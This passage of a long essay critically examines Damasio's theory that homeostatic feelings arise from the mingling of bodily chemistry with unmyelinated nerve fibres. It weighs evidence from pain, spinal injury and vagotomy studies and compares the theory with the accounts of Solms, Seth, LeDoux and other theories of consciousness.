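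This kind of signalling is older than nerves. Sponges have no nerve cells, but they use several of the chemicals that human nerve cells release. Carvalho and Damasio argue that evolution kept the old method alongside the synapse because it lets one cell influence thousands of others efficiently. It would be better suited to producing a mood than to moving the fingers.

There is good evidence that bare fibres can respond in this way. Researchers have applied serotonin, acetylcholine and ATP (the molecule that cells use to carry energy) to fibres of the vagus or to the bodies of its nerve cells, and recorded the effects. Some of the fibres came from the human stomach. It is less clear how much the chemicals normally change the signals that reach the brain, and Singer and Damasio acknowledge that few studies have identified the molecules involved.

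### Electric fields, leaky vessels and a brain inside a body

The second mechanism is *ephaptic coupling*, in which the electric field around one active fibre changes the voltage of its neighbours and makes them more or less likely to fire. Bare fibres in the vagus lie packed together in bundles, so the effect could be strong there. In 2013 Damasio and Carvalho gave it an important part in their theory, suggesting that it might synchronise many fibres so that tiny changes in single cells add up to a feeling.

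Singer and Damasio more cautiously say that ephaptic coupling is plausible in the nerves that serve the body's interior, but that further research must confirm it there. Much of the direct evidence comes from elsewhere. One study they cite found the coupling in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that people can live without and still be conscious.

The third mechanism depends on the blood. In most of the brain, the walls of the small blood vessels form the *blood–brain barrier*, which keeps out many substances. Two of the few regions without this barrier are the area postrema and the subfornical organ. The area postrema, next to the nucleus tractus solitarius, detects poisons in the blood and can make a person vomit. The subfornical organ detected the walker's concentrated blood when she was thirsty.

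Similar gaps occur outside the brain, in the clusters of nerve cells beside the spinal cord. When researchers inject a labelled protein into a vein, it leaks out around the cell bodies in these clusters but not into the part made up of fibres. Carvalho and Damasio infer that the cells can sample the blood directly and that the blood may affect how readily they fire. USC Dornsife's *feelings program* lists work that they and two colleagues presented in 2016 on how cells in these clusters excite one another without synapses.

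The fourth feature is the position of the nervous system. Damasio and Damasio point out that it lies entirely within the body it monitors and can change that body. When someone breaks a wrist, for example, the nervous system produces pain and also releases chemicals that reduce it. The Damasios think nothing in our relation to the outside world is comparable. This is the earlier idea of a loop between body and brain, with more emphasis on chemistry.

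The nervous system's position inside the body cannot by itself explain feeling, because the liver also lies inside the body, exchanges chemicals with the blood and changes the body. The Damasios would answer that the liver makes no maps. In the 2024 paper, they deny that plants and bacteria are conscious because these cannot represent their own condition. Their theory therefore requires both a map of the body and unusually close contact between the body and the nervous system that maps it.

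### Comingling

The relation between these two requirements has changed. In 2013 feeling was explained mainly by the map, with the unusual properties of the fibres as a first suggestion about its cellular basis. Carvalho and Damasio (2021), in *Interoception and the origin of feelings*, proposed that feeling depends both on these properties and on a unique interaction between the body and the central nervous system. By 2024 Damasio and Damasio were calling the "co-mingling" of neural and non-neural processes the main feature responsible for homeostatic feelings. Singer and Damasio also write that signals from the body and from the nerve cells "comingle", which they call an actual mixture.

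They contrast this mixture with a sketch. When the walker looks at the stream, her visual system makes a pattern that corresponds to it, as a sketch would, while the stream stays outside her and is unaffected. When she feels sick, the serotonin and the poison act on the same nerves that signal their presence. IAI's *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*, by the Damasios, describes the contact between body and nerves as so close that the two "seem to fuse". On this view, body and nerves make a feeling together, whereas in the 1990s Damasio treated a feeling as the brain's picture of the body.

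The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because every sense begins with contact between a nerve cell and something else. Light changes pigment molecules in the eye, and the acid in a lemon acts directly on cells in the tongue. Damasio's group can still point to a real difference, though one of degree, because in vision the contact ends at the first cell, while a bare fibre remains open to its surroundings all the way to the brain.

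Damasio's earlier work also poses a problem for this account, because it holds that the "as-if" loop can produce a feeling without the bodily change that the nerves are supposed to mix with. He could say that such feelings are faint copies of the original ones, or that some bodily signals are always present in the background. Either answer would mean that comingling does not determine what a particular feeling is like at a given moment.

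Singer and Damasio describe feelings as mapping the body's state in real time. But Knight's laboratory has found that the nerve cells in the hypothalamus and brain stem that control hunger and thirst also use cues from the outside world to anticipate changes in the body. Thirst eases soon after a person begins to drink, before much of the water has reached the blood, so the feeling is partly a prediction of the body's state.

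### Graded and all-or-nothing signals

Singer and Damasio also contrast two kinds of signalling. A nerve fibre either fires a pulse or does not, which they compare to the ones and zeros of a digital computer. Insulated fibres, which serve the senses, movement, language and reasoning, depend heavily on such pulses. The chemicals and electric fields around a bare fibre can change its voltage by any amount. Singer and Damasio call this analogue signalling and think it suits feelings, which also come in degrees. The sicker a person is, the worse she feels, and the feeling lasts until she recovers.

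But a bare fibre also fires all-or-nothing pulses. Small, graded changes in voltage fade over a short distance, and the gut is roughly half a metre from the brain, so the signals behind the walker's nausea have to travel most of the way as pulses. The graded changes can affect how many pulses a fibre sends and how much chemical it releases at its end. Singer and Damasio accept that some neurons use both kinds of signal.

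Insulated fibres can also signal degrees by firing more or less often, as touch fibres do for light and heavy pressure. The cells in the eye that detect light respond with graded voltages, although sight is Damasio's standard example of something we perceive but do not feel. Smell is a closer comparison, because the fibres from the nose to the brain are bare and tightly packed. Damasio and Carvalho class smell with sight and hearing, even though they mention the olfactory nerve as a place where ephaptic coupling probably occurs.

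Some signals from inside the body are very fast. Until about 2015, researchers thought that cells in the gut lining could signal to nerves only by releasing chemicals that drifted slowly to them. Berntson and Khalsa describe experiments in mice showing that some of these cells form synapses with the vagus nerve. These cells release glutamate, which the Damasios associate with the rapid systems for perceiving the outside world. They can pass on a signal about sugar in as little as 60 milliseconds. When researchers silenced the cells, the mice could no longer tell sugar from an artificial sweetener.

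Singer and Damasio say that interoception relies "mainly" on analogue-like processing, which allows for exceptions. But the gut cells show that the fast method can carry an important bodily signal, one that guides what an animal chooses to eat.

### How well supported each claim is

| Claim | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most vagal fibres carry signals to the brain, and most lack myelin | Measured | Counts under the microscope, including in human nerves |
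| Chemicals can act on bare fibres away from synapses | Measured | Recordings from nerves exposed to the chemicals |
| Some brain regions and clusters of sensory cells are open to the blood | Measured | Anatomy, and labelled proteins that leak out of the vessels |
| These influences regularly alter the signals that reach the brain | Plausible | The fibres are sensitive, but few studies have identified the chemicals at work |
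| Electric fields coordinate the fibres of the vagus | Plausible | Dense packing, and evidence from other nerve tissue |
| The mixing of body and nerve makes hunger or pain felt | Conjectural | Mainly that bare fibres are common where feelings seem to begin |

The theory depends on the claim in the last row. Carvalho and Damasio support it by noting that bare fibres and signalling without synapses are both common in the brain stem and in the nerves of the body's interior, the places they connect with feeling. The overlap may be a clue, but it could also arise because thin fibres that need few resources are good enough for most routine regulation of the body.

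Other scientists accept much of the physiology but draw no conclusion about feeling from it. A review of the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* notes that he describes similar interactions between the body's chemistry and its nerve cells without mentioning hunger, thirst or any other feeling. The reviewer thinks this leaves out what was new about nervous systems, but the physiology alone does not settle the disagreement.

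### Signals that nobody feels

If contact between body and nerve produces feeling, the many bodily signals that nobody feels need an explanation.

When a man stands up after lying on a sofa, blood drains towards his legs and the pressure in his neck falls. The walls of his arteries stretch less, so the sensors in them fire less. The nucleus tractus solitarius receives this weaker signal, and within seconds his heart beats faster and his vessels tighten. He notices nothing unless the reflex fails and he becomes dizzy. The signals arrive at the same nucleus as those behind the walker's nausea. Berntson and Khalsa write that most processing of signals from inside the body takes place outside awareness.

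In 2013, Damasio and Carvalho proposed that whether a person feels a disturbance in the body depends on how many nerve fibres it affects. A slight disturbance affects few fibres and may need no correction. A larger one affects more and sets off an automatic correction. A major one affects a great many, and the person feels it. This would explain why a filling bladder becomes harder and harder to ignore.

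However, some major disturbances are barely felt. Singer and Damasio list lack of oxygen among the causes of homeostatic feelings. But people who breathe thin air can lose consciousness with little distress, because the desperate need to breathe comes mainly from a build-up of carbon dioxide, which they go on exhaling. Air forces put pilots in low-pressure chambers to teach them to recognise the faint signs. A shortage of oxygen will kill a person within minutes, and the body has sensors for it, so the size of the threat cannot determine whether a signal is felt.

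Signals from the walker's subfornical organ contribute both to her thirst and to her kidneys' response, which she does not feel. The contact between blood and nerve cell is the same in both cases, so the difference presumably lies in where the signals go next and what the brain does with them. If so, comingling might be necessary for feeling, but it cannot be sufficient.

### Pain in insulated fibres

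Studying pain can help us judge whether comingling is necessary, because pain is one of Damasio's main examples of a homeostatic feeling and we know a good deal about pain fibres.

Someone who stubs a toe feels a sharp pain almost at once and a dull ache a moment later. *The functional and anatomical dissection of somatosensory subpopulations using mouse genetics* attributes the sharp, well-located pain to thinly insulated fibres and the more diffuse, slower pain to bare ones. This alone does little to weaken the theory, because Singer and Damasio count thinly insulated fibres among those open to their surroundings, and a dull ache is closer than a sharp pain to what they mean by a feeling.

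Thickly insulated fibres are a greater problem for the theory, which assigns them to touch and the other outward senses. *Coding of mechanical pain by myelinated and unmyelinated nociceptors in human hairy skin* points out that some of these fibres in the skin of primates respond to injury. Researchers have also used fine electrodes to stimulate them individually in people. According to *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans*, the volunteers felt pain, but the same current did not hurt when applied to similar fibres for touch.

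Chen, Thorell and colleagues (2026), in *Central role for fast nociceptors in mechanical nocifensive behavior and sensitization*, tested the insulated pain fibres more thoroughly. They bred mice in which light activated these fibres but not the bare ones. When the light activated the fibres, the mice pulled their paws away and made the facial expressions mice make in pain, and they avoided the place where it had happened. The team also studied a person who lacks thickly insulated fibres, and healthy volunteers whose thickly insulated fibres they had largely blocked. In both cases, pressing or pricking the skin hurt less than normal, and people did not pull away by reflex.

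These results weaken an argument from 2013. Damasio and Carvalho doubted that speed could explain where the body has myelin, because injury is urgent and yet many pain fibres lack myelin. It now seems that the body uses myelinated fibres for the most urgent part of pain. Fibres without myelin may serve where a short delay does no harm.

One defence of the theory is that the volunteers still felt some pain when their thick fibres were blocked, so bare and thinly insulated fibres clearly contribute. Damasio and Carvalho also note that bare fibres in the skin carry the pleasant side of touch, as in gentle stroking. The other defence is that the mixing could happen later, in the brain stem, where the nuclei that receive these signals have little myelin. That would reconcile the theory with the pain results, but the fact that 80 per cent of the fibres in the vagus are bare would then matter much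 less than the papers imply.

### People whose nerves are cut

If feeling depends on contact between body and nerve, cutting the nerves should reduce it. Spinal cord injuries provide the best evidence, because some sever the cord completely, and the brain then receives no signals through it from below the injury.

People with such injuries still have feelings, though these often seem weaker. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* summarises studies in which people whose cord was severed in the neck reported less anxiety and less intense emotions than healthy people. People with higher injuries, who have lost contact with more of the body, were less aroused by sexual pictures than people with lower injuries. In one group with injuries between the lower neck and the upper chest, those with weaker emotions tended to have poorer awareness of their heartbeat.

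Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss a study in which people with a completely severed spinal cord had trouble judging their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes, but recognised emotions in faces as well as other people did. Damasio would predict roughly this, since recognising fear in a face can rely on sight, while judging one's own fear should rely more on the body. Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012), in *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, gave the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale to 30 people with spinal cord injuries and 16 healthy people. The injured group reported feeling more detached from their bodies.

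These studies support the idea that signals from the body strengthen feelings and help make the body seem one's own. They do not show that the bare fibres in particular have these effects, because a spinal cord injury also cuts insulated fibres, takes away the power to move and changes a person's whole life. About 60 per cent of people with spinal cord injuries have some difficulty with attention, reasoning or other kinds of thinking, which could affect how they answer questions about emotion.

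Surgeons have also cut the vagus to treat stomach ulcers. Before good drugs existed, they often cut its branches to the stomach, or the whole nerve where it enters the abdomen, to reduce acid. The patients still felt pain, pleasure and fear. The operation left the branches to the heart and lungs intact, so it tested only part of the nerve.

Damasio's group reasonably replies that in all these cases the brain still receives signals from the body. The vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord, so it still reaches the brain when the cord is severed, and the cord remains when the vagus is cut. In both cases, blood also carries hormones and other chemicals to the open regions of the brain. No patient has lost all three routes and survived to report the effects, so studies of people with cut nerves can show only that no single route is indispensable.

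### Experiments that could help

Everyone agrees that the pulses reaching the brain matter. Damasio's proposal requires that the contact between body and nerve along the way contribute something more. The pulses and the contact normally occur together, so a useful experiment would have to separate them.

Researchers could record the pulses in a mouse's vagus nerve while it becomes sick, then use light to produce the same pattern in a healthy mouse, much as Chen and colleagues activated pain fibres. If the healthy mouse behaved as though it were sick and learned to avoid the place where it received the light, the pattern of pulses would be enough and the state of the gut would be irrelevant. If its heart and stomach reacted as in illness but it showed no aversion, that would be some evidence for comingling, though not conclusive, because an artificial pattern is never a perfect copy and avoiding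 a place does not prove that a mouse feels anything.

Damasio's theory could be tested in patients with implanted vagus nerve stimulators, who could describe their feelings as the current rose. Doctors use vagus stimulation to treat epilepsy and depression. Singer and Damasio take its promise in depression and anxiety as a sign that the nerve matters to feeling, though Havton and colleagues note that nobody knows how the treatment works. When Chen and colleagues gradually raised the current in a mouse's nerve, the thickly insulated fibres responded first and the bare ones last. Damasio's theory predicts that sickness, ease or malaise would appear, or change sharply, when the bare fibres began to respond. The current needed might be unsafe or uncomfortable. A positive result would also show only that bare fibres lead to feelings, perhaps because of where they end in the brain rather than because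 they are bare.

To test comingling, researchers would need a drug that blocks the receptors along the fibres but leaves the pulses unchanged. If people given the drug felt less hungry or less sick although the same signals were reaching their brains, the contact would contribute something to the feeling that the pulses do not. If they felt just as hungry or sick, bare fibres would be one more way of getting information to the brain. Camara, Filippetti and Sel (2025), in *Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness*, review many recordings of how the heart, lungs and stomach influence the brain's electrical activity, but only some attempts to establish cause and effect. Singer and Damasio ask for better tasks to measure interoception and a clearer picture of which nerves produce which feelings, but they don't propose a test that would distinguish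 comingling from ordinary signalling.

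## 2021 to 2025: the claim that feeling is conscious by nature, and rival theories

In his work with Carvalho and Singer, Damasio tried to explain how signals from the body become feelings, but not why the organism should experience anything. He had often treated feelings as something a mind needs to become conscious. In *Feeling & Knowing* (2021) and the papers after it, he started instead from the view that hunger, thirst and pain are already conscious, and that the rest of the mind becomes conscious through them.

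### Being, feeling and knowing

Damasio kept the book short because readers of his longer ones had missed the ideas he cared about most. The psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh writes in his review, *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, that Damasio describes three stages in the evolution of life.

*Being* began with the first cells. Damasio calls their mindless sensing and responding "non-explicit" intelligence. *Feeling* came with nervous systems, and he thinks it started as basic well-being and discomfort. *Knowing* is the stage at which an organism experiences images, thoughts and memories as its own.

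The earlier stages continue alongside the later ones, so the thirsty walker has all three. Her kidneys hold back water without her knowledge, she feels thirsty, and she knows that she is the one who sees the stream and who once fell ill after drinking from another.

Damasio also wished he had written "extended mind" in 1999 instead of "extended consciousness", his term for the awareness of a remembered past and an expected future. He argued that whatever makes one image conscious would also make a million images conscious. When the walker starts to think about the village, she has more in her mind but is conscious in the same way.

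Lundh found a contradiction in the scheme. Feelings appear at the second stage and consciousness at the third, which suggests that some feelings are not conscious. Yet Damasio writes in the same book that all feelings are conscious. In 1999 he had argued that some are not, because we often realise suddenly that we are anxious and can tell that the anxiety began earlier. Lundh suspects that Damasio uses the word "consciousness" in more than one sense.

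The later papers mostly remove the contradiction. The Damasios propose, in a paper partly reproduced in Choe Lab's *Feelings are the source of consciousness* (2023), that a continuous flow of homeostatic feelings automatically links a mind to its organism. These feelings include hunger and pain, as well as fainter ones such as those of breathing and body temperature. Their essay for IAI says that feelings "illuminate all the other contents of mind". On this view, consciousness begins at the second stage and spreads to the mind's other contents at the third.

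It is still unclear how the claim applies to a person who discovers that she has been anxious all along. Marchetti (2026), in *Conscious experience and emotion*, retells an example. You are lying in bed when you hear glass break in another room, and you listen hard for a burglar. Then you hear the cat scrambling about, and only now do you notice your racing heart and tense muscles. On his 2021 account, Damasio could say either that your body was in the state of fear and the feeling came later, or that you felt afraid from the start but were attending to the noise. Nobody knows how to tell these apart, because you can report on those seconds only once they are over.

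### The argument from function

Damasio's reason for thinking that feelings must be conscious is that they would otherwise be useless. In Nautilus' *What's So Hard About Understanding Consciousness?*, a conversation with Anil Seth from 2022, he says that homeostatic feelings are spontaneously conscious "or they would not be of any value to us". Singer and Damasio write that feelings the organism did not know about could not guide its responses. Damasio and Damasio contrast the hidden self-regulation of plants and bacteria with a life "regulated by choice and deliberation", which they think feelings make possible. We can put these remarks together as one argument:

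1. A homeostatic feeling carries information about how well the organism's life is going.
2. This information can guide deliberate action only if the organism knows it.
3. Homeostatic feelings do guide deliberate action.
4. So the organism knows its homeostatic feelings, which means that they are conscious.
5. Organisms with such feelings managed their lives better, and natural selection kept the feelings for that reason.

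The first premise is true of most feelings, which carry information about the body. But the body has this kind of information before anyone feels it, and can have it without any feeling. The walker's subfornical organ detects that her blood is too concentrated whether or not she feels thirsty. *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, a 2020 review, notes that the body also monitors heart rate, blood pressure, blood glucose and inflammation, and that this monitoring does not always produce a conscious sensation.

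The argument depends mainly on its second premise. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room, and a hand pulls back from a hot pan before the person feels pain. Damasio accepts that such corrections need no experience, which is why his argument concerns *deliberate* action. But "know" has two meanings. The walker may know about her lack of water in the sense that she can use the fact in planning, remember it and mention it to a companion, or in the sense that she experiences thirst. The second premise is almost certainly true if "know" has the first meaning, but step 4 requires the second meaning.

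Harnad, who raised the same difficulty about the 1999 book, uses robots to make this point. In *Why a disposition to feel and then to do* (University of Southampton), he observes that even simple robots can withdraw a damaged limb, or learn to. They need sensors for this, but it is not clear why they would need feelings. In *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (National Humanities Center, 2011), he imagines a robot that can do everything a person can. It could look for water, compare two routes to it and complain of thirst. If it felt nothing, feeling would not be necessary for any of this, and if it did feel thirst, we would still have to explain what the feeling added.

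Damasio could reply that evolution did not build us like robots, and that living creatures may deliberate by feeling even if other things could deliberate without feeling. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that feelings *must* be conscious to be useful.

There is also some evidence that people can be guided by states they do not feel. In experiments that Marchetti describes, researchers showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice, while they judged whether a clearly visible face was male or female. Afterwards they tried a fruit drink. Those who had seen happy faces liked the drink more and drank more of it than the others, although the groups reported no difference in how they felt. Marchetti thinks they probably did feel something but could not reflect on it or report it. People also hardly deliberate over how much they sip. But Damasio made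 a similar claim in the 1990s, when he argued that somatic markers can steer people's choices without their noticing the markers.

LeDoux goes further. He believes that planning, deliberation and even much of ordinary conversation can proceed without consciousness, according to Lundh's review of his book, *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*. If he is right, the second premise is false when "know" means "experience".

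Step 5 is plausible, but it leaves the same gap as the 2018 evolutionary argument. If the experience of thirst simply is a certain activity in the body and brain, selection could favour that activity and the experience would come with it, but we would still not know why the activity is an experience.

The argument from function supports only the more modest conclusion that information about the body has to reach the parts of the brain that plan and choose. Global workspace theorists say the same about every conscious content, so the argument gives no reason to prefer Damasio's theory to theirs.

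### Damasio on the hard problem

In *The Strange Order of Things* Damasio mentioned the hard problem only in a short aside. In *Feeling & Knowing* he called it "the wrong question", because its usual wording mentions only the brain. A year later he told Seth that it was a "hard obstruction", and then that there was really no hard problem. He thought its framing made consciousness look impossible to explain. He believed science had gradually solved the mysteries of the universe and saw no reason why consciousness should be different.

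The objection to the words "in the brain" is fair, but changing them doesn't remove the question. We can still ask why physical processes in the brain and the body give rise to experience, and nothing about the stomach or the vagus nerve makes the answer obvious. Chalmers had already put the question more generally in his original paper, which Solms quotes: "Why should physical processing give rise to a rich inner life at all?"

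The record of science is a good reason to keep looking for an explanation of consciousness, but it is not itself an explanation. Chalmers also argued that consciousness is different from other things science has explained. Scientists usually explain something by finding the mechanism that performs a function, as the heart's contractions explain how blood circulates. Chalmers thinks this method leaves out experience, as the lemon example illustrates. Damasio would have to answer the remaining question or show that it is confused.

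Critics disagreed over whether he had done so. Publishers Weekly's *Feeling & Knowing* (2021) judged his theory credible. A reviewer quoted in Book Marks' *Feeling & Knowing* thought he had "adroitly dodged" the problem by calling events in the nervous system "images" and "feelings", which makes them sound conscious already. In the same review, reposted by kangilee in *Is It Possible to Explain How Consciousness Works?*, the reviewer argues that Damasio's image of a bear and the fear are both patterns of firing nerve cells, so combining them produces only a bigger pattern.

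This criticism is partly unfair. Damasio allows images to be unconscious, so his use of the word "image" does not assume consciousness, and he does not think that a feeling is only a pattern in nerve cells. But a mixture of nerve signals and body chemistry is still a physical process, and calling it a feeling assumes what we wanted to understand.

The phrase "spontaneously conscious" has the same weakness, though it is not empty. It means that nothing further has to happen to a feeling before the organism experiences it. In 1999 Damasio thought that a second-order map had to represent how an object was changing the body, and higher-order theorists think the mind has to represent its own state. By 2021 he denied that feelings need either, and he could be wrong about that. But ruling out these requirements doesn't explain why feelings are conscious.

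Damasio's account can look circular to a newcomer. In her review for Undark, Emily Cataneo wrote that feelings get their power from a conscious mind, yet we can be conscious because we have feelings. *The Criticality of Consciousness*, a 2025 paper, includes the similar complaint that theories like Damasio's have confused matters by looking for the objective basis of experience in subjective feelings. Damasio can escape the circle by saying that feeling is the first consciousness, rather than what produces it, but he would then have to explain feeling itself.

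### Solms: a feeling that nobody feels

Solms gives the best defence of Damasio's position. He agrees with Chalmers that we can sensibly ask why seeing does not go on "in the dark", because much of it does. People can perceive, learn and remember without being aware of it, so experience will always look optional if we start from vision. But Solms asks who has ever heard of a feeling that you cannot feel. He concludes that Chalmers was looking at the wrong function, and that it would be perverse to ask why feeling is accompanied by experience.

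Damasio is right that an unfelt feeling makes no sense, but this follows from the meaning of the word "feeling". Knowing that every widow has been married does not tell us whether the woman next door is a widow. In the same way, knowing that every feeling is felt does not tell us whether a given activity in the brain stem is a feeling, or why it should be one.

Solms therefore adds two further steps, one of them philosophical. He thinks it is a mistake to say that the brain produces experience, as the liver produces bile. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a 2021 review, explains his comparison with a thunderstorm. Lightning does not cause thunder, because both are appearances of the same electrical discharge. Likewise, the walker's thirst and the brain activity a scientist could record would be appearances of one underlying process, the first from the inside and the second from the outside.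 On this view, we should look for that process instead of asking how one appearance turns into the other.

The other step is to say what the process is, and for this he uses the *free energy principle* of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to this principle, a living thing has to stay within a small range of the states it could be in. A human body at 37°C is in that range, and one at 20°C is not. To stay there, the organism needs something like a model of its body and surroundings, which predicts what its senses should report. The difference between the prediction and the report is an error, which the organism can reduce by acting, as when the walker drinks, or by correcting the model.

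For a single signal, the quantity that Solms calls free energy is

F = ½(ωe² − log ω)

where *e* is the error and *ω* is the *precision*, or how much confidence the organism places in the signal. Large errors raise F, and they raise it more when the organism trusts the signal. Confidence can change too. F is lowest when ω equals 1 divided by e², so if the errors keep coming out at about 2 units, confidence settles at a quarter, and if they shrink to 1 unit, it rises to 1.

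Solms identifies affect with this adjustment of confidence. Uncertainty about whether a need will be met feels unpleasant when it grows and pleasant when it shrinks. He calls consciousness "felt uncertainty".

Solms does not think that everything that reduces its errors is conscious. He excludes thermostats and the system that regulates our blood pressure. He argues that feeling arises when an organism has several needs, cannot meet them all at once, and faces a situation that neither evolution nor habit has prepared it for. A walker, for example, may be thirsty, tired and afraid of falling ill. She cannot add these needs up, because how much thirst matters compared with tiredness depends on the circumstances. Her brain has to keep them distinct, and Solms thinks that is why thirst does not feel like tiredness. Once she has learned what to do, the response becomes automatic and the feeling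 is no longer needed.

Solms's account improves on Damasio's 2013 proposal that we feel the disturbances that affect the most nerve fibres. It explains why people do not feel their blood pressure being corrected when they stand up, since they have nothing to decide. Incurable pain looks like a counterexample, because it can go on for years without surprise or a choice to make. Solms could answer that the body's basic expectations come from evolution and experience cannot revise them, so the prediction error never goes away.

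But he has still not shown why the process should feel like anything. He acknowledges part of the difficulty, saying that nothing about reducing free energy distinguishes conscious from unconscious processes, and that the values involved could in principle be plain numbers. He introduces felt quality where the brain has to keep different needs apart, and compares it to colour coding. However, a system can keep quantities apart without feeling any difference between them, as a household budget does with rent and food.

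Some people object that an unfeeling creature could do all this. Solms replies that perhaps it could, but walking does not strictly require legs either, and we do walk on legs. This is a good answer to Harnad's robot, since evolution only had to find one way of doing the job. It is a less good answer to Chalmers, because we can see from a leg's anatomy why it carries a body, but we cannot see from precision why a toothache hurts.

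### Seth: feeling as a prediction

Seth also believes that consciousness is rooted in the need to stay alive, and he acknowledges Damasio's influence. They disagree about what a feeling is. For Seth, the brain never has direct access to the world or to the body. It receives signals, guesses what caused them, and keeps correcting its guess. What we experience is the guess. *From hidden springs to endless oceans*, a 2026 paper, quotes his description of the experiences of having and being a body as "Bayesian best guesses" that help to keep us alive. (Bayes's rule says how to revise a probability when new evidence comes in.)

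On this account, the walker's thirst is her brain's estimate of the state of her body and of what will happen if she does not drink. The theory easily explains why thirst fades early, which is hard to explain if feelings map the body in real time, as Damasio proposes.

In his conversation with Seth, Damasio asked what prediction adds, since he thought access to the body's interior was enough, "prediction or no prediction". Seth replied that predictions bring experience about rather than merely add to it. He also said it was an empirical question whether experience requires a predictive model or whether a simpler exchange between brain and body would do.

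Seth was also cautious about the phrase "spontaneously conscious". He allowed that some predictions may regulate the body without our being aware of them. He is surely right, since the brain predicts and adjusts blood pressure without our noticing, but this means that prediction alone cannot make a bodily state conscious.

He approaches the hard problem more modestly than Damasio does. He wants to explain, for one property of consciousness after another, why a particular pattern of activity goes with a particular kind of experience, for example why seeing a face differs from feeling sad. He hopes that the hard problem will dissolve along the way, but he can make progress even if it doesn't, without claiming to have solved it. Damasio says there is no hard problem, but that claim depends on an account of feeling that he has not finished.

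### LeDoux: no fear without thought

LeDoux rejects the starting point that Damasio, Solms and Seth share. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), he argues that we inherited a *defensive survival circuit* from other animals, not a fear circuit. This circuit detects threats and sets off protective behaviour and bodily changes, an ability he thinks may be as old as life. He argues that cognitive circuits in the cortex produce fear itself.

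Engelen and Mennella (2023), in *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness*, set out the steps. Suppose the walker meets her adder again. Her visual cortex represents the snake. In working memory, which holds a few things in mind at a time, her brain combines this representation with what she knows about snakes. She is not yet conscious of anything. Her brain then represents that combination again, together with memories about herself and the effects of the survival circuit, such as her pounding heart. She becomes afraid only at this point, and her fear is roughly a thought that she, in particular, is in danger.

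LeDoux and Damasio disagree partly because they use different examples. LeDoux has worked mostly on fear, and Damasio could accept that a full-blown fear of snakes needs memory and some idea of oneself, but he would not accept this for thirst. They would still disagree if they both discussed thirst. According to Lundh, LeDoux places all feelings, including hunger and thirst, in the "conscious realm", above cognition. LeDoux also says that the body is "embrained", meaning that it affects the mind by being represented in the brain, whereas Damasio thinks that the body itself helps to make a feeling.

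Lundh suspects that LeDoux is reluctant to attribute feelings to the older circuits because he doubts that we could have evidence for them. According to *The hatching of consciousness*, a 2021 review essay, LeDoux treats what people say as the gold standard for whether they experienced something. That rule is sensible for experiments on adults, but it has a drawback as a test of his theory. A person needs working memory and some concept of herself to report a feeling, so anyone who had feelings without these abilities could not tell us, and the rule could never turn up a counterexample.

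His opponents have the reverse problem. *Affect before diagnosis*, written in Panksepp's tradition, concedes that nobody can demonstrate empirically that affect in the deep brain is experienced. Both sides agree that deep circuits drive behaviour, so each can already account for a child with no cortex who laughs, or a person who flinches at a picture she did not consciously see. Such cases therefore will not settle whether the affect is experienced.

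### Theories that start from the cortex

Singer and Damasio contrast their view with global workspace theory, integrated information theory and higher-order theories. They grant that all three contribute something valuable to understanding rich human experience, but they believe that even a highly integrated system needs an "anchor" of homeostatic feelings and a feeling self before consciousness can emerge. Damasio had similarly written in *Feeling & Knowing* that integrating more information enlarges a mind's scope but does not make it conscious or give it knowledge of whose mind it is.

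Singer and Damasio state this contrast without arguing for it, and each of the other theories can accommodate feelings in its own way. Some workspace theorists, for example, have developed an account of emotion that uses Damasio's "as-if" loop. Engelen and Mennella explain that on this account the brain represents bodily changes in several stages, from single features in the brain stem to whole patterns in the insula. A person feels an emotion when one of these representations wins the competition for the workspace. If none does, the person may act angrily without feeling angry.

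| Theory | What a feeling is | Where it arises | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damasio's | The body's state, conscious without any further step | In the body and brain stem together, then also in the cortex | Someone who has lost all bodily feeling but still sees and hears consciously |
| Solms's | Felt uncertainty about a need | In the upper brain stem | Strong feelings where no need is at stake and nothing is uncertain |
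| Seth's | The brain's best guess about the body | In the brain's predictive model | Feelings that stay the same whatever the brain expects |
| LeDoux's, and other higher-order theories | A state that the mind represents as its own | Mainly in the front of the cortex | Feeling in someone who cannot represent herself as having it |
| Global workspace | A bodily signal available to the whole brain | In a network of frontal and parietal cortex | Feeling that the person cannot use in planning or report |
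| Integrated information | One part of a unified whole | Wherever integration is greatest, probably at the back of the cortex | Consciousness that fails while integration stays high |

Most of the entries in the last column are hard to observe, and researchers have seldom tried to test the theories against each other. *Consciousness science* cites a survey in which only 15 per cent of experiments on theories of consciousness ended up challenging a theory, and only 7 per cent tested more than one.

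The best-known exception appeared in Nature in 2025. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory, using predictions that supporters of both had agreed on in advance. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Integrated information theory predicted that activity in areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front when the picture vanished. The researchers found little sign of either, although other predictions of both theories held up.

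The result is almost no evidence for or against Damasio's theory. The volunteers were awake and healthy, so on his account they had bodily feelings the whole time, whatever was on the screen. As in the Weizmann experiment, comparing two conditions would cancel those feelings out. The experiment was designed to find what distinguishes seeing one thing from seeing another, not to explain why there is somebody there to see it, which is what Damasio is trying to do.

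To test Damasio's claim, researchers would have to change the feeling while keeping the picture the same. One way would be to briefly quieten the nuclei in the brain stem that receive signals from the body, without disturbing the neighbouring ones that keep the cortex awake. Damasio would expect the picture to fade from the volunteer's consciousness along with the feeling of her body. Workspace theorists would expect her to go on seeing it and to say afterwards that she had felt strangely numb. The two sets of nuclei are too close together for anyone to do this safely in people yet, though focused ultrasound may eventually make it possible.

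## 2026: which beings can feel, from bacteria to machines

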